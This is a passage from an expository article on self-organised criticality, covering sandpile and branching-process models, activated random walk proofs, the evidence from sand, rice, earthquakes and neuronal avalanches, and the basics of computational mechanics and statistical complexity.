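To get the whole distribution, suppose that an active site activates two others with probability $p$ and none otherwise, so that $\sigma = 2p$. An avalanche in which $k$ sites branch contains $2k+1$ sites. Counting the possible family trees gives its probability, and for large $k$ this simplifies:

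$$P(k) = \frac{1}{k+1}\binom{2k}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{k+1} \approx \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{\pi}}\;\frac{[4p(1-p)]^k}{k^{3/2}}.$$

At $p = 1/2$, the square bracket equals 1, which leaves a power law with exponent 3/2. When $p$ is below 1/2, the bracket is less than 1 and cuts the power law off exponentially. The cut-off begins around $k = 100$ when $\sigma = 0.9$ and around $k = 10,000$ when $\sigma = 0.99$. Moving ten times closer to the critical point makes the average avalanche ten times larger and the largest common ones a hundred times larger. Avalanche durations also follow a power law at the critical point, with exponent 2.

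Like the mean-field theory of the magnet, this theory is an approximation. It ignores the fact that grains on a grid often return to sites that have already toppled, as they did at the centre of the 3-by-3 grid. *Scale Invariant Avalanches* (2011) notes that the exponent 3/2 holds on a real lattice only above four dimensions. The approximation can be exact in systems where every part affects every other. *A universal route from avalanches in mean-field models with random fields* (2025) derives a branching process exactly from a model magnet and from a model bundle of breaking fibres. A well-mixed critical system should therefore have an exponent of 3/2, but a two-dimensional critical pile need not.

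So far $p$ has been fixed from outside. In *Self-Organized Branching Processes*, Zapperi, Lauritsen and Stanley let the avalanches change it. In a Manna pile where a site topples on receiving a grain only if it already holds one, $p$ is the fraction of sites with a grain. Each avalanche starts with one new grain, and if it can run for $n$ generations before it reaches the edge, an average of $(2p)^n$ grains fall off. With 20 generations and $p = 0.49$, the average loss is 0.67 of a grain, less than the one added, so the pile gains grains and $p$ rises. With $p = 0.51$, the average loss is 1.49 grains, so the pile loses grains and $p$ falls. Gains and losses balance only at the critical point, $p = 1/2$.

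The pile tunes itself to the critical point only if grains leave at the edge and nowhere else. *Self-organized branching processes*, a sequel, adds dissipation by letting grains disappear inside the pile as well, and finds that the pile then settles below the critical point. On average, one grain must leave for each that arrives, so if every toppling destroys a hundredth of a grain on average, the average avalanche cannot exceed a hundred topplings, no matter how large the pile is. *How self-organized criticality works* recovers the critical branching process only in the limit where such losses vanish.

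### Density as a hidden control parameter

In a sandpile on a grid, the density, or average number of grains per site, plays the same role as $p$. Watkins and colleagues describe how feedback regulates it. Large avalanches in a dense pile carry grains off the edge and lower the density, while the small avalanches in a sparse pile lose no grains, so each new grain raises it.

Dickman and colleagues connect this feedback to an ordinary phase transition. They close the pile by joining opposite edges, so that no grain can leave, and they add none. The experimenter now sets the density, which becomes the control parameter. At low density the toppling soon stops and cannot restart, so the pile is in an absorbing state, one that it can enter but never leave. At high density the toppling goes on indefinitely. The order parameter is the fraction of active sites. In a closed relative of the Manna pile,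 it rises continuously from zero at a density of about 0.949 in one dimension and about 0.717 in two.

Suppose we open the edges again and add a grain only when all activity has stopped. While the density is above the threshold, the pile stays active and loses grains without gaining any, so the density falls. Once it drops below the threshold, activity stops and added grains raise it again. The density can therefore settle only at the threshold. If this is right, the sandpile has a familiar kind of critical point, and its only novelty is a feedback that holds the density, which is the control parameter, at that point.

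### A discrepancy in the fourth decimal place

The theory predicts that the driven pile's density equals the closed pile's threshold density. For the original model on the square grid, the driven density is 17/8, or 2.125. A site can hold three grains without toppling, so most of the pile is not on the verge of toppling. Early simulations put the threshold at 2.1250 ± 0.0005, so the theory seemed right.

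Fey, Levine and Wilson (2009), in *Driving Sandpiles to Criticality and Beyond*, measured the threshold on closed grids up to 16,384 sites wide. They added grains until every site had toppled at least once, since toppling in a closed pile can never stop after that. The threshold came out at 2.125288, with an uncertainty below one in the sixth decimal place. It differs from the driven density by about one part in 7,400. They found larger differences on other networks of sites:

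| Network | Driven density | Threshold density |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 1 |
| Square grid | 2.125 | 2.125288 |
| Ladder | 1.605662 | 1.6082 |
| Bracelet (a ring with every link doubled) | 2.5 | 2.496608 |
| Complete graph ($n$ sites, all linked) | about $n/2$ | about $n$ |

The failure can be seen on the bracelet, where a site topples by sending two grains to each neighbour, so toppling never changes whether a site holds an odd or an even number. Once the pile is full, nearly every even site holds two grains and nearly every odd site holds three, so the density is two plus the fraction of odd sites. Grains landing at random move that fraction towards one half, but it is only 0.4966 when the pile first begins to shed sand in bulk, and it keeps rising slowly afterwards.

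*The approach to criticality in sandpiles* (2010) proves that the density on another network instead rises to 1.6689 and then falls back towards 5/3. Numerical results suggest that the square grid behaves the same way, though nobody has proved it. In *Critical densities in sandpile models with quenched or annealed disorder*, Fey and Meester (2012) show that the two densities also differ in a model that is not fully deterministic, a version of the Manna model with quenched (frozen) randomness.

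Part of the theory still holds, because the networks that Fey and colleagues could solve do have a phase transition at the closed pile's threshold density. Hardly any grains leave the pile below that density, while a substantial share leave above it. But the driven pile continues past that density through a range of slightly different critical states, contrary to Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld's claim that a pile stays at the critical point once it gets there.

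### Proofs for activated random walk

The original pile's rules preserve traces of its past, as the odd and even sites of the bracelet do. A model with more randomness should lose these traces faster and might match the theory exactly. The main candidate is activated random walk, in which particles wander at random and a particle alone on a site falls asleep at rate $\lambda$. A sleeping particle stays where it is until another arrives and wakes it. In the driven version, particles leave at the edges, and a new one arrives only when all the others are asleep.

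Hoffman, Johnson and Junge (2024) proved in *The density conjecture for activated random walk* that, in one dimension, the driven density equals the threshold density of the closed system. This was the first proof of the equality for any model that fits Bak's picture. They also proved that many particles released at one site spread out until they reach the same density. They then proved, in *The hockey-stick conjecture for activated random walk* (2024), that the density of an initially empty line rises in step with the number of particles added until it reaches the threshold and then stays there, as Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld had claimed for their own model. In their simulation of 2,000 sites with $\lambda = 0.8$, the graph rises in a straight line to about 0.889 and then runs flat, like a hockey stick.

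The contrast with the original sandpile is sharpest on the complete graph, where the sandpile's two densities differ by a factor of two. In *Scaling limit and density conjecture for activated random walk*, Junge, Kaufman and Meisel (2026) proved that both densities of activated random walk on this graph equal $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, or 0.44 when $\lambda = 0.8$. In a closed system below that density, the number of jumps before every particle sleeps is at most proportional to the number of sites. Above it, the number of jumps grows exponentially. No one has yet proved the equality for grids of two or more dimensions, which include the case that Bak and his colleagues began with.

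Equal densities do not guarantee large avalanches, which need a separate proof. Johnson, Junge and Meisel (2026) give one for a line of $n$ sites in *Stationary activated random walk*. They first show that in the driven state, every stretch much longer than $\log n$ almost certainly has a density close to the threshold. Suppose $\varepsilon m$ particles are then added at the midpoint, one at a time, where $\varepsilon$ is a small fraction. If none of the resulting avalanches travelled further than $m$ sites, all the new particles would still be inside a stretch of about $2m$ sites, making its density too high by $\varepsilon/2$. So at least one avalanche almost certainly goes further, and each has a chance of at least about $1/(\varepsilon m)$ of doing so. Because $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, the chance that an avalanche travels further than $m$ sites falls more slowly than $1/m$.

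This establishes a heavy tail but not an exact power law, and the exponent is known only from simulation. For a closely related model, the probability that an avalanche covers more than $k$ sites falls roughly as $k^{-0.26}$. Johnson and colleagues also prove that adding far fewer than $n$ new particles is enough to remove the system's dependence on its previous steady state. The original sandpile loses this dependence far more slowly, which probably explains why its density depends on details that should not matter.

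### Ingredients, and the objection that slow driving is tuning

Watkins and colleagues separate the symptoms of self-organised criticality from its causes. For them, a system is self-organised critical if it shows all of the following:

- non-trivial scaling, limited only by the size of the system and independent of any control parameter;
- power-law correlations in both space and time;
- apparent self-tuning to a critical point.

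They then propose three conditions that may together be sufficient to produce this behaviour:

- a non-linear interaction between the parts, normally a threshold;
- activity that comes in avalanches;
- driving that is much slower than the avalanches.

The original sandpile meets all three conditions, but its toppling counts don't scale simply. Watkins and colleagues themselves cite the forest-fire model as a reason to suspect that the conditions are not sufficient. Given the bookkeeping argument above, one missing condition may be that nothing disappears except at the edge.

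Slow driving has attracted the most criticism. The next grain can't be added until every site has stopped toppling, however far away. Something must therefore monitor the whole pile, and physicists debating this called it a babysitter or a farmer. Without this monitoring, grains can instead arrive at some rate $h$ and leave at some rate $\epsilon$. Dickman and colleagues show that the pile is then critical only in the limit where both rates and their ratio $h/\epsilon$ go to zero. Dickman, Vespignani and Zapperi conclude in *Self-organized criticality as an absorbing-state phase transition* that the usual rules place the model in this limit, making it "critical by definition".

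Dhar replies that tuning a rate to zero is not unnatural, since experimenters can do it easily and nature often does. The magnet's iron has to be at 770 °C, no hotter or cooler, whereas a pile only has to receive its grains slowly enough, and an even slower supply also works. Geological faults meet this condition naturally, building up stress over decades or centuries and releasing it within minutes. The objection does have some force, because large avalanches take longer than small ones, so a larger pile needs slower driving. Self-organised criticality removes the need to set a parameter to a particular non-zero value, but it still requires the driving to be slow enough.

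### Earthquakes and forest fires

Real systems often lose energy everywhere, not just at their edges. Zeev Olami, Hans Jacob Feder and Kim Christensen built this into a model of earthquakes in 1992. Each site of a grid carries a stress of any value up to a limit. Stress rises at the same slow rate at every site until one reaches the limit and slips. Its stress drops to zero, and each of its four neighbours gains a fraction $\alpha$ of the stress released. Neighbours pushed past the limit slip in turn, and the chain of slips is one earthquake. Away from the edges, slips conserve stress when $\alpha = 1/4$ but lose a fifth of the slipping site's stress when $\alpha = 0.2$.

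The accounting used for the sandpile does not rule out very large earthquakes, because the earthquake model is loaded differently. A sandpile gains one grain between avalanches, whereas every site in the earthquake model gains stress at once, so a large grid can take in more stress between earthquakes than a small one. How much more depends on how far the most heavily stressed site usually is from its limit. If that gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of sites, the total load stays the same and the average earthquake size stays bounded. If it shrinks more slowly, the average can grow with the grid.

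It has therefore been hard to determine whether such a system is truly critical. *Self-organization without conservation* (2009) studies this question by adding this kind of loading mechanism to the self-organised branching process. Watkins and colleagues cite that paper, among other works, for the conclusion that some of these systems need a second separation of time scales, which amounts to carefully adjusting parameters.

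The forest-fire model shows what that adjustment involves. On each step, a tree grows on an empty site with probability $p$, and lightning strikes a site with a much smaller probability $f$. A strike on a tree burns the whole cluster of trees connected to it, and the fire is over before any new tree grows. In the steady state, fires must destroy trees as fast as they grow. If a fraction $\rho$ of the sites have trees, the average fire therefore burns

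$$\frac{p\,(1-\rho)}{f\,\rho}$$

trees. With trees on 40% of the sites and 1,000 times as much growth as lightning, this comes to 1,500 trees. The ratio $p/f$ now sets the scale of the fires, which in the sandpile depended only on the size of the grid. Larger fires require rarer lightning. But on any finite grid, if lightning is too rare the trees fill the grid and burn all at once. The right ratio lies between two wrong ones and changes with the size of the grid, which makes it much more like the temperature of a magnet than the sandpile's slow driving was. Even in the limit of very rare lightning, according to Watkins and colleagues, the model lacks proper scaling.

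### Self-organised bistability

The feedback between loading and loss does not require a continuous transition. Muñoz (2016), in *Self-Organized Bistability Associated with First-Order Phase Transitions*, applies it to a discontinuous one, at which a quiet and an active phase can coexist. The difference shows in a mean-field equation for the activity $\rho$, here the fraction of active sites, which *Feedback mechanisms for self-organization to the edge of a phase transition* (2020) gives as

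$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = a\rho - b\rho^2 - \rho^3.$$

The control parameter $a$ rises with the load on the system. If $b$ is positive, activity grows smoothly from zero as $a$ passes zero, as in the sandpile. If $b$ is negative, a little activity triggers more. With $b = -2$, for example, the steady states are $\rho = 0$ and $\rho = 1 \pm \sqrt{1+a}$. When $a$ is between $-1$ and 0, the quiet state and the larger active state are both stable, and the system's history determines which one it is in.

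If $a$ rises slowly while the system is quiet and falls while it is active, the system stays quiet until $a$ reaches 0, when activity jumps to 2 (in the equation's arbitrary units). Activity then declines as $a$ falls, reaching 1 at $a = -1$, where it collapses to zero. The cycle repeats, so the system never settles at a single critical value. In a system that extends through space, activity can also start in one place and spread, and the feedback drives the system towards the region where the quiet and active phases coexist.

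Muñoz developed the theory because recordings of activity in the brain and elsewhere often show two typical levels, whereas a critical system would have no typical level. The theory may also describe ordinary sand better than the original sandpile model does. Dhar describes piles of roughly spherical grains that build up to a degree or two steeper than the angle at which they settle, then return to that angle in one big slide.

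## Evidence for self-organised criticality in nature

### Sand

The first laboratory tests of Bak's theory used real sand, and most of them contradicted it. In 1989 Heinrich Jaeger, Chu-heng Liu and Sidney Nagel filled a semicircular drum with a radius of 5 cm with grains about half a millimetre across and slowly tilted it. Sand left the drum in large slides at nearly regular intervals, and they found no power law. In 1990 Held and colleagues added grains one at a time to a conical pile on a disc, pausing whenever an avalanche began. Piles smaller than about 50 grain diameters had power-law avalanches that obeyed finite-size scaling, but piles of around 100 grain diameters produced large periodic slides.

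*A sandpile experiment and its implications for self-organized criticality and characteristic earthquake* (Yoshioka, 2003) recounts both experiments and adds a similar one with beach sand on discs 2 to 8 cm wide. With grains averaging 0.75 mm, avalanches roughly followed a power law on the smaller discs, but large, almost periodic slides also occurred on the 8 cm disc. With 0.4 mm grains, the large slides appeared at about 5 cm, and little else occurred on the 8 cm disc. For both grain sizes, the large slides appeared when the disc was roughly 100 grains across. In a critical system, a larger pile should extend the power law to larger avalanches, but in these sandpiles the power law broke down as the pile grew.

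Nagel's group attributed this to the difference between the angle at which a real pile slides and the angle at which it settles. Adding one grain of diameter $d$ changes the angle of a slope of length $L$ by about $d/L$ radians. If the two angles differ by 2°, or 0.035 radians, one grain is enough to make up the difference on any slope shorter than about 30 grains. Small piles would then show a power law only because they are too small to have two distinct angles. Yoshioka objects that a grain's stability depends on its neighbours, not on how far the slope extends below it. He suspects the cause is a change in how the pile carries its weight, but could not establish the mechanism.

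### Rice

In 1996 Frette, Christensen, Malthe-Sørenssen and three colleagues reported in *Avalanche dynamics in a pile of rice* that long grains produced self-organised criticality and rounder ones did not. According to *Stretched exponentials and power laws in granular avalanching* (Head and Rodgers, 1998), the rice fell between two closely spaced vertical plates. For long grains, avalanche sizes followed a power law with an exponent just above 2. For rounder grains they followed a stretched exponential, in which frequency falls as $e^{-(x/x_0)^\gamma}$, where $x$ is the energy released divided by the width of the pile. With the measured $\gamma = 0.43$ and $x_0 = 0.45$, avalanches become 11 times rarer between $x=1$ and $x=10$, and 600 times rarer between 10 and 100. A power law with exponent 2 would make them 100 times rarer over each range.

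Head and Rodgers trace the difference to momentum. Round grains roll, pick up speed and knock others loose, whereas long grains tend to slide slowly in clusters. The sandpile model has no momentum, so it suits sliding grains better. Their model, which includes both kinds of motion, reproduces the stretched exponential closely, but its power laws have exponents between 1.1 and 1.6 instead of the measured value. The model also casts doubt on another power law, which experimenters had found by timing coloured grains as they crossed a pile of long-grained rice. It produces nearly the same distribution of crossing times whether or not its avalanches follow a power law.

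Later experiments applied stricter tests. Aegerter, Günther and Wijngaarden found finite-size scaling in a three-dimensional rice pile, with a size exponent of 1.21 (*Avalanche dynamics, surface roughening and self-organized criticality*, 2003). *Relation between self-organized criticality and grain aspect ratio in granular piles* (2012) compares rice, lentils, quinoa and mung beans. Three of the four seemed to have power-law avalanches, but only rice also showed finite-size scaling and satisfied the expected relation between its exponents.

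Watkins and colleagues consider the Oslo model, a sandpile variant inspired by the rice experiments, to have the best experimental support of any model of granular material. Real piles can therefore organise themselves to a critical state. In the rice experiments, however, the shape of the grains could prevent this, whereas Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld had expected it to happen whatever the details of the system.

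### Earthquakes and solar flares

Earthquakes follow a power law called the Gutenberg–Richter law. An increase of one in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, and earthquakes that large are about ten times rarer. Bak took this as a sign that the Earth's crust is critical, and argued that a large earthquake starts just as a small one does, which would make its size impossible to predict. But Yoshioka describes evidence that some individual faults seem to produce earthquakes of similar size at fairly regular intervals, and that these large events are more frequent than the power law for smaller ones implies. On such a fault, a long quiet period means that the next large earthquake is near, whereas in Bak's account it means that the wait will probably be longer still.

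The energies of solar flares follow a power law over more than eight powers of ten, a far wider range than rice-pile experiments can cover. A sandpile-like model from 1991 reproduces this power law, but it also predicts that flares occur at random times, independently of one another. Watkins and colleagues cite one set of X-ray observations that supports this prediction and another that contradicts it.

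### Neuronal avalanches

In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz published the best-known evidence from living tissue. They recorded electrical activity in pieces of rat cortex with an eight-by-eight grid of electrodes that lacked the four corners. *Wilson–Cowan Equations for Neocortical Dynamics* describes both cultures, which produced bursts of activity spontaneously, and slices, which stayed silent until the experimenters added stimulating drugs. Beggs and Plenz divided time into bins of about 4 milliseconds and defined an avalanche as a run of consecutive bins that each contained at least one active electrode. Its size is the number of activations and its duration is the number of bins.

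Avalanche sizes followed a power law with exponent 3/2, up to a cut-off at about the number of electrodes. When Beggs and Plenz used only 30 or 15 of the electrodes, the cut-off moved down accordingly. Durations fell with an exponent near 2, over a much shorter range. On average, activity at one electrode led to activity at one other. Both exponents and this average of one match a critical branching process.

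A further test uses the exponents together. Suppose that sizes follow $s^{-\alpha_s}$, that durations follow $T^{-\alpha_T}$, and that an avalanche of duration $T$ has a typical size proportional to $T^\gamma$. Counting the same avalanches by size or by duration must give the same total, so

$$P(T) = P(s)\,\frac{ds}{dT} \propto T^{-\gamma\alpha_s}\,T^{\gamma-1}.$$

Since $P(T)$ is also proportional to $T^{-\alpha_T}$, the powers of $T$ must match, which gives

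$$\frac{\alpha_T-1}{\alpha_s-1} = \gamma .$$

Physicists call this the crackling-noise relation because it also applies to the irregular pops of magnets and crumpling paper. For a size exponent of 3/2 and a duration exponent of 2, it gives $\gamma = (2-1)/(3/2-1) = 2$, so an avalanche that lasts twice as long should be four times as large. A critical branching process also has $\gamma = 2$, because if it survives for $T$ generations, it typically grows to about $T$ active sites, so its total size is about $T^2$.

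The relation also holds in systems that are not critical, as Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra (2026) point out in *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis*, although many researchers have used it as a test of criticality. Its derivation assumes only power laws and a link between size and duration. A simple example is the running count of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses, which is a single quantity with no interacting parts that could undergo a phase transition. Each excursion away from zero counts as an avalanche, and the area under it is the avalanche's size. Durations have exponent 3/2. An excursion of $T$ tosses typically reaches a height of about $\sqrt{T}$, so its area is about $T^{3/2}$ and the size exponent is 4/3. The relation therefore holds exactly: $(3/2-1)/(4/3-1) = 3/2$.

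### Is it a power law?

Early studies often did no more than fit a straight line to a log-log plot. Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman proposed a stricter method in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009):

1. Choose a smallest size $x_{\min}$ above which the power law is supposed to hold, and estimate the exponent from the $n$ events above it. The estimate that makes the data most probable is
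$$\hat\alpha = 1 + n\Big/\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{x_i}{x_{\min}},$$
with a standard error of about $(\hat\alpha-1)/\sqrt n$.
2. Measure the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fit (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). Repeat for other values of $x_{\min}$ and keep the one with the smallest gap.
3. Generate a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted power law, and fit each in the same way. If no more than a tenth of them have a larger gap than the real data, reject the power law.
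4. Fit alternatives such as the exponential and lognormal distributions, and compare how probable each makes the data.

For example, if the logarithms in the first step average 2 over 10,000 avalanches, the exponent is 1.5 with an error of 0.005. The third step is needed because the first two produce an exponent for any data, and the fourth is needed because a sample can be too small to rule anything out.

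Plenz and two colleagues responded to the criticism that power laws had been fitted by eye in *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches*. They analysed recordings from living rats and monkeys and from isolated tissue, and again found a size exponent close to 1.5. A power law fitted better than an exponential, lognormal or gamma distribution. This is a good response, though an array of 60 electrodes covers a range of sizes of less than two powers of ten before the cut-off.

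### Power laws without a critical point

Even a well-established power law may have a cause other than criticality. In *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality* (2017), Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe simulated networks of neurons that fired irregularly, away from any critical point. They still found power laws and the scaling expected of critical avalanches. They found the same statistics after replacing the neurons with independent random units. Units that don't influence each other can still produce bursts if their firing rates rise and fall together.

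The measured exponents also depend on the analysis. Longer time bins merge separate avalanches into larger ones, and a higher threshold for counting an electrode as active breaks large avalanches into pieces. Sipling and colleagues cite many experiments with size exponents other than 3/2. *Statistical Evaluation of Waveform Collapse Reveals Scale-Free Properties of Neuronal Avalanches* reports a duration exponent close to 3/2 in six cultures. If the size exponent were also 3/2, the crackling-noise relation would give $\gamma = 1$ instead of 2.

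Defenders of criticality can explain some of this variation. Tawan Carvalho, Mauro Copelli and colleagues (2021) took models with the same critical exponents as a branching process and analysed their output as if it were experimental data, using only a small sample of simulated neurons and adjusting the time bins. The apparent exponents shifted to values like those found in anaesthetised rats, but only when the models were very close to their critical point. This explanation also weakens the exponents as evidence, because an exponent that depends on sampling and bin width cannot identify a universality class by itself.

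Sampling also distorts estimates of the branching parameter $\sigma$. In a branching process, the correlation between activity now and activity $k$ steps later is proportional to $\sigma^k$. Recording only a few neurons reduces this correlation by the same factor at every $k$. If $\sigma = 0.98$ and the factor is 0.1, the correlation is 0.098 after one step and 0.096 after two. Taking the one-step value as $\sigma$ would place the network far below its critical point, but dividing the two-step value by the one-step value recovers 0.98. *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems* (Jens Wilting and Viola Priesemann, 2018) applied this idea over many steps to recordings from rats, cats and monkeys, and typically found $\sigma$ to be about 0.98. This puts the cortex near the critical point but measurably below it, where the average avalanche would contain $1/(1-0.98)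 = 50$ activations.

### Critical, but not self-tuned

A system may also simply be near an ordinary critical point. *Avalanches, Barkhausen Noise, and Plain Old Criticality* (Olga Perković, Karin Dahmen and James Sethna, 1995) argues this for magnets, which respond to a changing field in bursts, or avalanches. The control parameter in the paper's model is the amount of disorder in the magnet. Even with 50% more disorder than at the critical point, avalanche sizes follow a power law over two powers of ten. Many experiments cover about that range, so the power laws they find can be explained without self-tuning.

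The control parameter could also sweep back and forth through its critical value, as the physicist Didier Sornette suggested in 1994. In a branching process whose control parameter $\sigma$ is near its critical value of 1, the frequency of avalanches of size $k$ is roughly proportional to $k^{-3/2}e^{-k(1-\sigma)^2}$. Avalanches of size $k$ are therefore common only while $\sigma$ is within about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of 1. If $\sigma$ drifts steadily through this range, it spends a time proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$ there, so the frequency of these avalanches over the whole sweep falls as $k^{-3/2}\times k^{-1/2} = k^{-2}$. This is still a power law, though steeper than the one at the critical point, and the system never settles at that point.

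Rainfall seems to behave somewhat like a self-organised critical system. Watkins and colleagues describe a 2006 study in which Ole Peters and David Neelin treated water vapour as the control parameter and rain as the order parameter. Rain increases abruptly above a certain amount of vapour, and its fluctuations peak nearby, as happens at a continuous phase transition. Evaporation adds vapour until the air passes this point and showers remove it again, so the atmosphere spends much of its time near the transition without settling at it. A 2012 study of brain scans found that brain activity similarly wanders around a percolation transition. This kind of feedback resembles the sandpile's, but Bak made the stronger claim that the system reaches the critical point itself.

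### The brain debate in 2025 and 2026

Supporters of the critical brain hypothesis have moved from fitting power laws to using them to explain other observations. *Allometric scaling of brain activity explained by avalanche criticality* (Simões, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) considers why neurons in larger brains fire less often. It derives from avalanche statistics that total activity in a critical system must grow more slowly than the system's size, and confirms this in simulated neurons and standard sandpile models. The predicted exponents agree with measurements across mammal species. This is useful support because it connects avalanches to an independent observation. But because the derivation starts from the avalanche statistics, another mechanism that produced the same statistics might explain the firing rates equally well.

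Sipling and colleagues propose such a mechanism. Firing uses up resources, such as the chemical stores at synapses, that take much longer to recover. Their level therefore reflects recent activity, and this "memory" can link distant neurons. In one simulation they cite, avalanches follow power laws when the recovery time is about 25 to 82 times the time scale of firing. Below that range there is little activity, and above it activity never stops. They conclude that the brain may be in a broad phase with long-range correlations, so it would not need to be tuned to a single point.

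Such a wide range is suggestive, but a finite system with a single critical point can also look critical over a wide range, as the disordered magnet does. A larger simulation could help separate the explanations, because the range should narrow as the system grows if there is only a single critical point, but keep its width if there is a true critical phase.

Experiments that disrupt the power law have not settled the matter either. In 2005 Clayton Haldeman and Beggs used drugs to make cortical tissue more or less excitable, and avalanche sizes departed from a power law in both cases, as the criticality hypothesis predicts. Ma and colleagues later blocked vision in one of an animal's eyes, which disrupted the power law in its visual cortex, but the power law returned over about a day. The recovery looks like self-tuning, but Sipling and colleagues reply that slow resources would also need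 time to recover. To distinguish these explanations, they suggest gradually adding a drug that slows the cells' energy supply. The power law should soon become an exponential if the tissue is near a critical point, but persist if it is in a broad phase.

Supporters also disagree about which transition the brain is supposed to be near. *Self-organization to multicriticality* (Sormunen, Gross and Saramäki, 2025) lists the onset of activity, of synchrony and of chaos as candidates. In its simulation, a network of 50 oscillators adjusts its connections until it is at two transitions at once, one to oscillation and one to spatial patterns. The model shows that the candidates need not exclude one another, although it isn't meant to be a realistic brain. Having several candidates also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because evidence against one transition leaves the others open.

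### Models and observations

Watkins and colleagues reduce Bak's theory to the core claim that some systems in nature tune themselves to a phase transition. Simulations support this claim well. For example, the Oslo and Manna models have different rules but show the same robust scaling and critical exponents. Outside simulations, Watkins and colleagues found "no unambiguous, unquestioned evidence" for the claim as of 2015, and they were puzzled that something expected under such general conditions is so rarely seen.

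Self-organised criticality is difficult to confirm in nature partly because Bak's theory is about correlations across space and time, which are hard to measure. Most studies measure the distribution of avalanche sizes instead, but this is an unreliable substitute, since some sandpile models in which grains move in only one direction have power-law avalanches and no spatial correlations. Watkins and colleagues think self-organised criticality may occur in earthquakes, solar flares and rainfall, but is almost certainly not ubiquitous.

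## Computational mechanics and the measurement of structure

A power law describes how often avalanches of each size occur, so shuffling their order would not change it. Computational mechanics studies how a process's future depends on its past, which shuffling would destroy. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced it in 1989 to fill a gap in statistical physics, which used entropy to measure how random a process is but lacked a corresponding measure of how structured it is.

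The entropy of a quantity $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$ is

$$H[X] = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

bits. It is 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin and zero for a coin that always lands heads. Low entropy is not the same as structure, though. A run of nothing but heads and a strict alternation of heads and tails are both perfectly predictable, but only someone predicting the alternation has to remember anything, namely which side came last.

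Order parameters don't fill the gap either, because a physicist has to guess the right one first. Aguilar points out in *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) that, without an external magnetic field, the magnetisation is zero both in a paramagnet, whose spins point at random, and in an antiferromagnet, whose neighbouring spins point in opposite directions.

Another candidate is Kolmogorov–Chaitin complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string. Crutchfield (2011), in *Between order and chaos*, objects that this also measures randomness. A random string has no description much shorter than itself, so it counts as maximally complex. For long strings from a stationary source, the program's length grows in proportion to the entropy. No algorithm can compute this length for every string. Crutchfield and Young instead proposed measuring how much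 of a process's past a predictor needs to store.

### Sorting pasts by their futures

The theory deals with a stationary process, an endless sequence of symbols whose statistics do not change over time. Let $H(L)$ be the entropy of a block of $L$ consecutive symbols. The difference $h_\mu(L) = H(L)-H(L-1)$ is the uncertainty about a symbol that remains when an observer knows the $L-1$ symbols before it. As $L$ grows, it falls towards the entropy rate,

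$$h_\mu = \lim_{L\to\infty}\left[H(L)-H(L-1)\right] = \lim_{L\to\infty}\frac{H(L)}{L},$$

which is the randomness per symbol that no amount of past data can remove.

An observer could predict as well as possible by memorising the whole past, but most of it is usually irrelevant. Crutchfield and Young's rule is to treat two pasts as the same if they give the same predictions. With $\overleftarrow{x}$ for a past and $\overrightarrow{X}$ for the future,

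$$\overleftarrow{x}\sim\overleftarrow{x}' \quad\text{if and only if}\quad P(\overrightarrow{X}\mid\overleftarrow{x}) = P(\overrightarrow{X}\mid\overleftarrow{x}').$$

A causal state is a set of all the pasts that are equivalent in this sense. Each new symbol lengthens the past and may move the process to another causal state. The epsilon-machine consists of the causal states and the probabilities of these moves,

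$$T^{(x)}_{ij} = P(\text{symbol } x \text{ and next state } j \mid \text{current state } i).$$

The current state and the next symbol determine the next state, a property called unifilarity. If two pasts are in the same state, every continuation has the same probability after either one, including those that begin with a given symbol $x$. Once $x$ has followed both pasts, the probabilities of everything after it are therefore also the same, so the two extended pasts are again in the same state.

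The long-run probabilities $\pi_i$ of the states solve $\pi = \pi T$, where $T$ is the sum of the $T^{(x)}$ over all symbols. The statistical complexity is the entropy of the states:

$$C_\mu = -\sum_i \pi_i\log_2\pi_i .$$

It is the average number of bits about the past that an optimal predictor has to store. The machine also gives the entropy rate, as the average uncertainty about the next symbol when the state is known:

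$$h_\mu = -\sum_i\pi_i\sum_x P(x\mid i)\log_2P(x\mid i).$$

An older measure of structure, excess entropy, uses only the observed symbols. It is the mutual information between the past and the future, or the number of bits by which knowing the one reduces uncertainty about the other. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, also write it as a sum:

$$E = I[\overleftarrow{X};\overrightarrow{X}] = \sum_{L=1}^{\infty}\left[h_\mu(L)-h_\mu\right].$$

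Each term is the amount by which an observer who looks only at blocks of $L$ symbols overestimates the randomness.

### Four processes

For a fair coin, every past gives the same prediction, so there is one causal state. The entropy rate is 1 bit per symbol and the statistical complexity is zero. A coin that always lands heads also has one state and zero complexity, even though its entropy rate is zero.

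The period-2 sequence 010101… has two causal states, one for pasts that end in 0 and one for pasts that end in 1. Each occurs half the time, so $C_\mu$ is 1 bit, while $h_\mu$ is zero. Before the first observation, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so $h_\mu(1)=1$. The first symbol determines all later ones, so the excess entropy is also 1 bit.

The golden mean process never produces two 0s in a row. After a 1, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and after a 0 it is always 1. The even process produces 1s only in blocks of even length, such as 0110011110. Both have two causal states:

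| Process | Causal state | If the next symbol is 0 | If the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden mean | A: last symbol was 1 | probability 1/2, go to B | probability 1/2, stay in A |
| Golden mean | B: last symbol was 0 | never happens | probability 1, go to A |
| Even | A: even number of 1s since the last 0 | probability 1/2, stay in A | probability 1/2, go to B |
| Even | B: odd number of 1s since the last 0 | never happens | probability 1, go to A |

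In each process, state A leads to B half the time and B always leads back to A, so the process spends two thirds of its time in A. The statistical complexity is therefore $-\tfrac23\log_2\tfrac23-\tfrac13\log_2\tfrac13 = 0.918$ bits. The next symbol has 1 bit of uncertainty in A and none in B, so the entropy rate is 2/3 of a bit per symbol.

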